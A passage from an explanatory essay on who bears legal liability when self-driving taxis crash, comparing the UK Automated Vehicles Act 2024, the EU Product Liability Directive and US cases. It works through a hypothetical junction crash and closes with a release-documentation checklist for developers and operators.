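The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the safety principles, also divides a human driver's legal responsibilities among several parties. The law firm CMS notes that the Act is not yet fully in force.

The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the developer or manufacturer, answers for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute, have enough money and competence for the job, and keep the vehicle safe and legal after approval. A **licensed operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, and deals with problems such as breakdowns. One company may hold both roles.

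The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could drive and may have to take over later. Prosecutors can't charge this person over the way the car drives itself. The protection does not cover other duties, such as insurance, and it can end if the person ignores a proper request to take over. A passenger in a driverless taxi is not a user-in-charge and has no driving duties, so they hardly need this protection. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

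The government can fine either company, order changes, or suspend its permission to operate. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Prosecutors can also charge a named individual at the company. Charging that person resembles the blank check but is much fairer, because it punishes them for failures of honesty rather than for everything a taxi does.

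An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products. Under the new directive, software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

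Three changes matter most for a taxi:

- A manufacturer is liable for defects in updates that it controls, and for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. It can't escape by showing that the car was sound on the day of sale.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
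- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

National traffic law applies alongside the directive. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper is not at fault.

### American cases

The United States has no national scheme of this kind, so injured people rely mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. Companies have settled the best-known cases. Uber reached an agreement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to the pedestrian its taxi dragged.

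In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, which requires driver supervision, ran through a junction in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It put the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

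The jury blamed both the inattentive driver and the company that sold the system, whereas in Tempe only the driver faced criminal charges. But when blame is divided by percentage and each defendant owes only its own share, the injured person may never collect the share of a defendant who cannot pay.

### One crash under two systems

Suppose one company develops the taxi's software and another runs the service. On a wet night, a taxi reaches a junction where the give-way line has worn away. It stops and sends a query to a remote assistant about whether it has priority. An update ten days earlier introduced a fault that makes a waiting taxi move off after 20 seconds. The assistant, overloaded with requests, takes 35 seconds to answer. By then the taxi has pulled out and hit a cyclist, whose losses come to £200,000.

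The crash required all three failures. If the line had been visible, the taxi would have given way without asking. If it had received an answer within 20 seconds, it would have waited for the cyclist, and with the old software it would have stayed where it was. The developer, the operator and the council could each truthfully say that the crash would not have happened without the other two parties' failures.

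In England, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the cyclist claims from the taxi's insurer. The cyclist only has to show that the taxi caused the accident while driving itself, and receives £200,000, or less if riding without lights contributed to the crash. The insurer then seeks to recover the money from the others responsible. If a court held the developer 70% responsible and the operator 30%, the insurer would recover £140,000 from the developer and £60,000 from the operator.

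The insurer would probably recover nothing from the council. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords decided that an English authority's duty to maintain a road does not include painting warnings on it. The insurer would have a better case if the council's own roadworks had removed the line.

**In an EU country,** the cyclist could claim the equivalent sum from the developer under the new directive if the taxi entered service after the start date. The faulty update is the defect. The late answer and the worn line do not reduce what the developer owes the cyclist, but the developer can try to recover part of the money from the operator and the road authority under national law. The directive also covers some digital services that a product needs to function. It is debatable whether a human assistant's late answer counts as part of such a service.

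The cyclist has to prove more under the directive than in England. In Germany, a claim against the keeper's insurer would probably be easier. The remaining duties fall as follows:

| Duty | England | EU country |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Both companies give information to the authorities, and state inspectors can investigate without assigning blame | The developer reports to the approval authority and discloses evidence if a court orders it |
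| Repair | The developer corrects the update and the operator fixes its staffing, or they risk losing permission to operate | The developer corrects the update, and the authorities can order a recall |
| Accept blame | Anyone who knew of the fault or hid it | Much the same, under national criminal law |

The remote assistant is unlikely to pay anything under either system, since employers normally bear the cost of their employees' mistakes. But the log shows a 35-second delay beside the assistant's name, and colleagues may well treat that as the cause. In England, the council may also leave the line unpainted, because it can avoid liability without fixing the junction.

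### What to put in writing before release

A developer can settle much of this before anyone gets hurt. Before each release, it should have signed documents that state:

1. **Who approved the release.** This person needs the authority to refuse it and enough information to judge it. Nobody junior should sign for a decision made above them.
2. **What the software cannot do.** The operator should confirm in writing that it accepts each known limit. Sparrow would let the manufacturer pass on responsibility this way, but only for limits that it has disclosed.
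3. **What happens when a remote answer is late.** The document should set the longest acceptable wait, the most requests one assistant may handle, and what the taxi does in the meantime. Assistants should be able to answer "I can't tell" without a penalty.
4. **Who pays first.** The developer, the operator and their insurers should agree to compensate the injured person promptly and argue about shares afterwards. Their contract can divide the cost between them, but under the EU directive it cannot take away the injured person's rights.
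5. **Who explains.** One named person should contact the injured person or the family, preserve the taxi's records and give the authorities a full account.
6. **Who can stop the service.** Someone must be on duty with the power to withdraw an update at night. Someone else should report worn markings to the council and keep taxis away from the junction until it repaints them.

The companies should then rehearse their response to the junction crash late on a Saturday night by telephoning the people named in the documents. If the person who can withdraw the update doesn't answer, appointing a deputy is more urgent than improving the contract.
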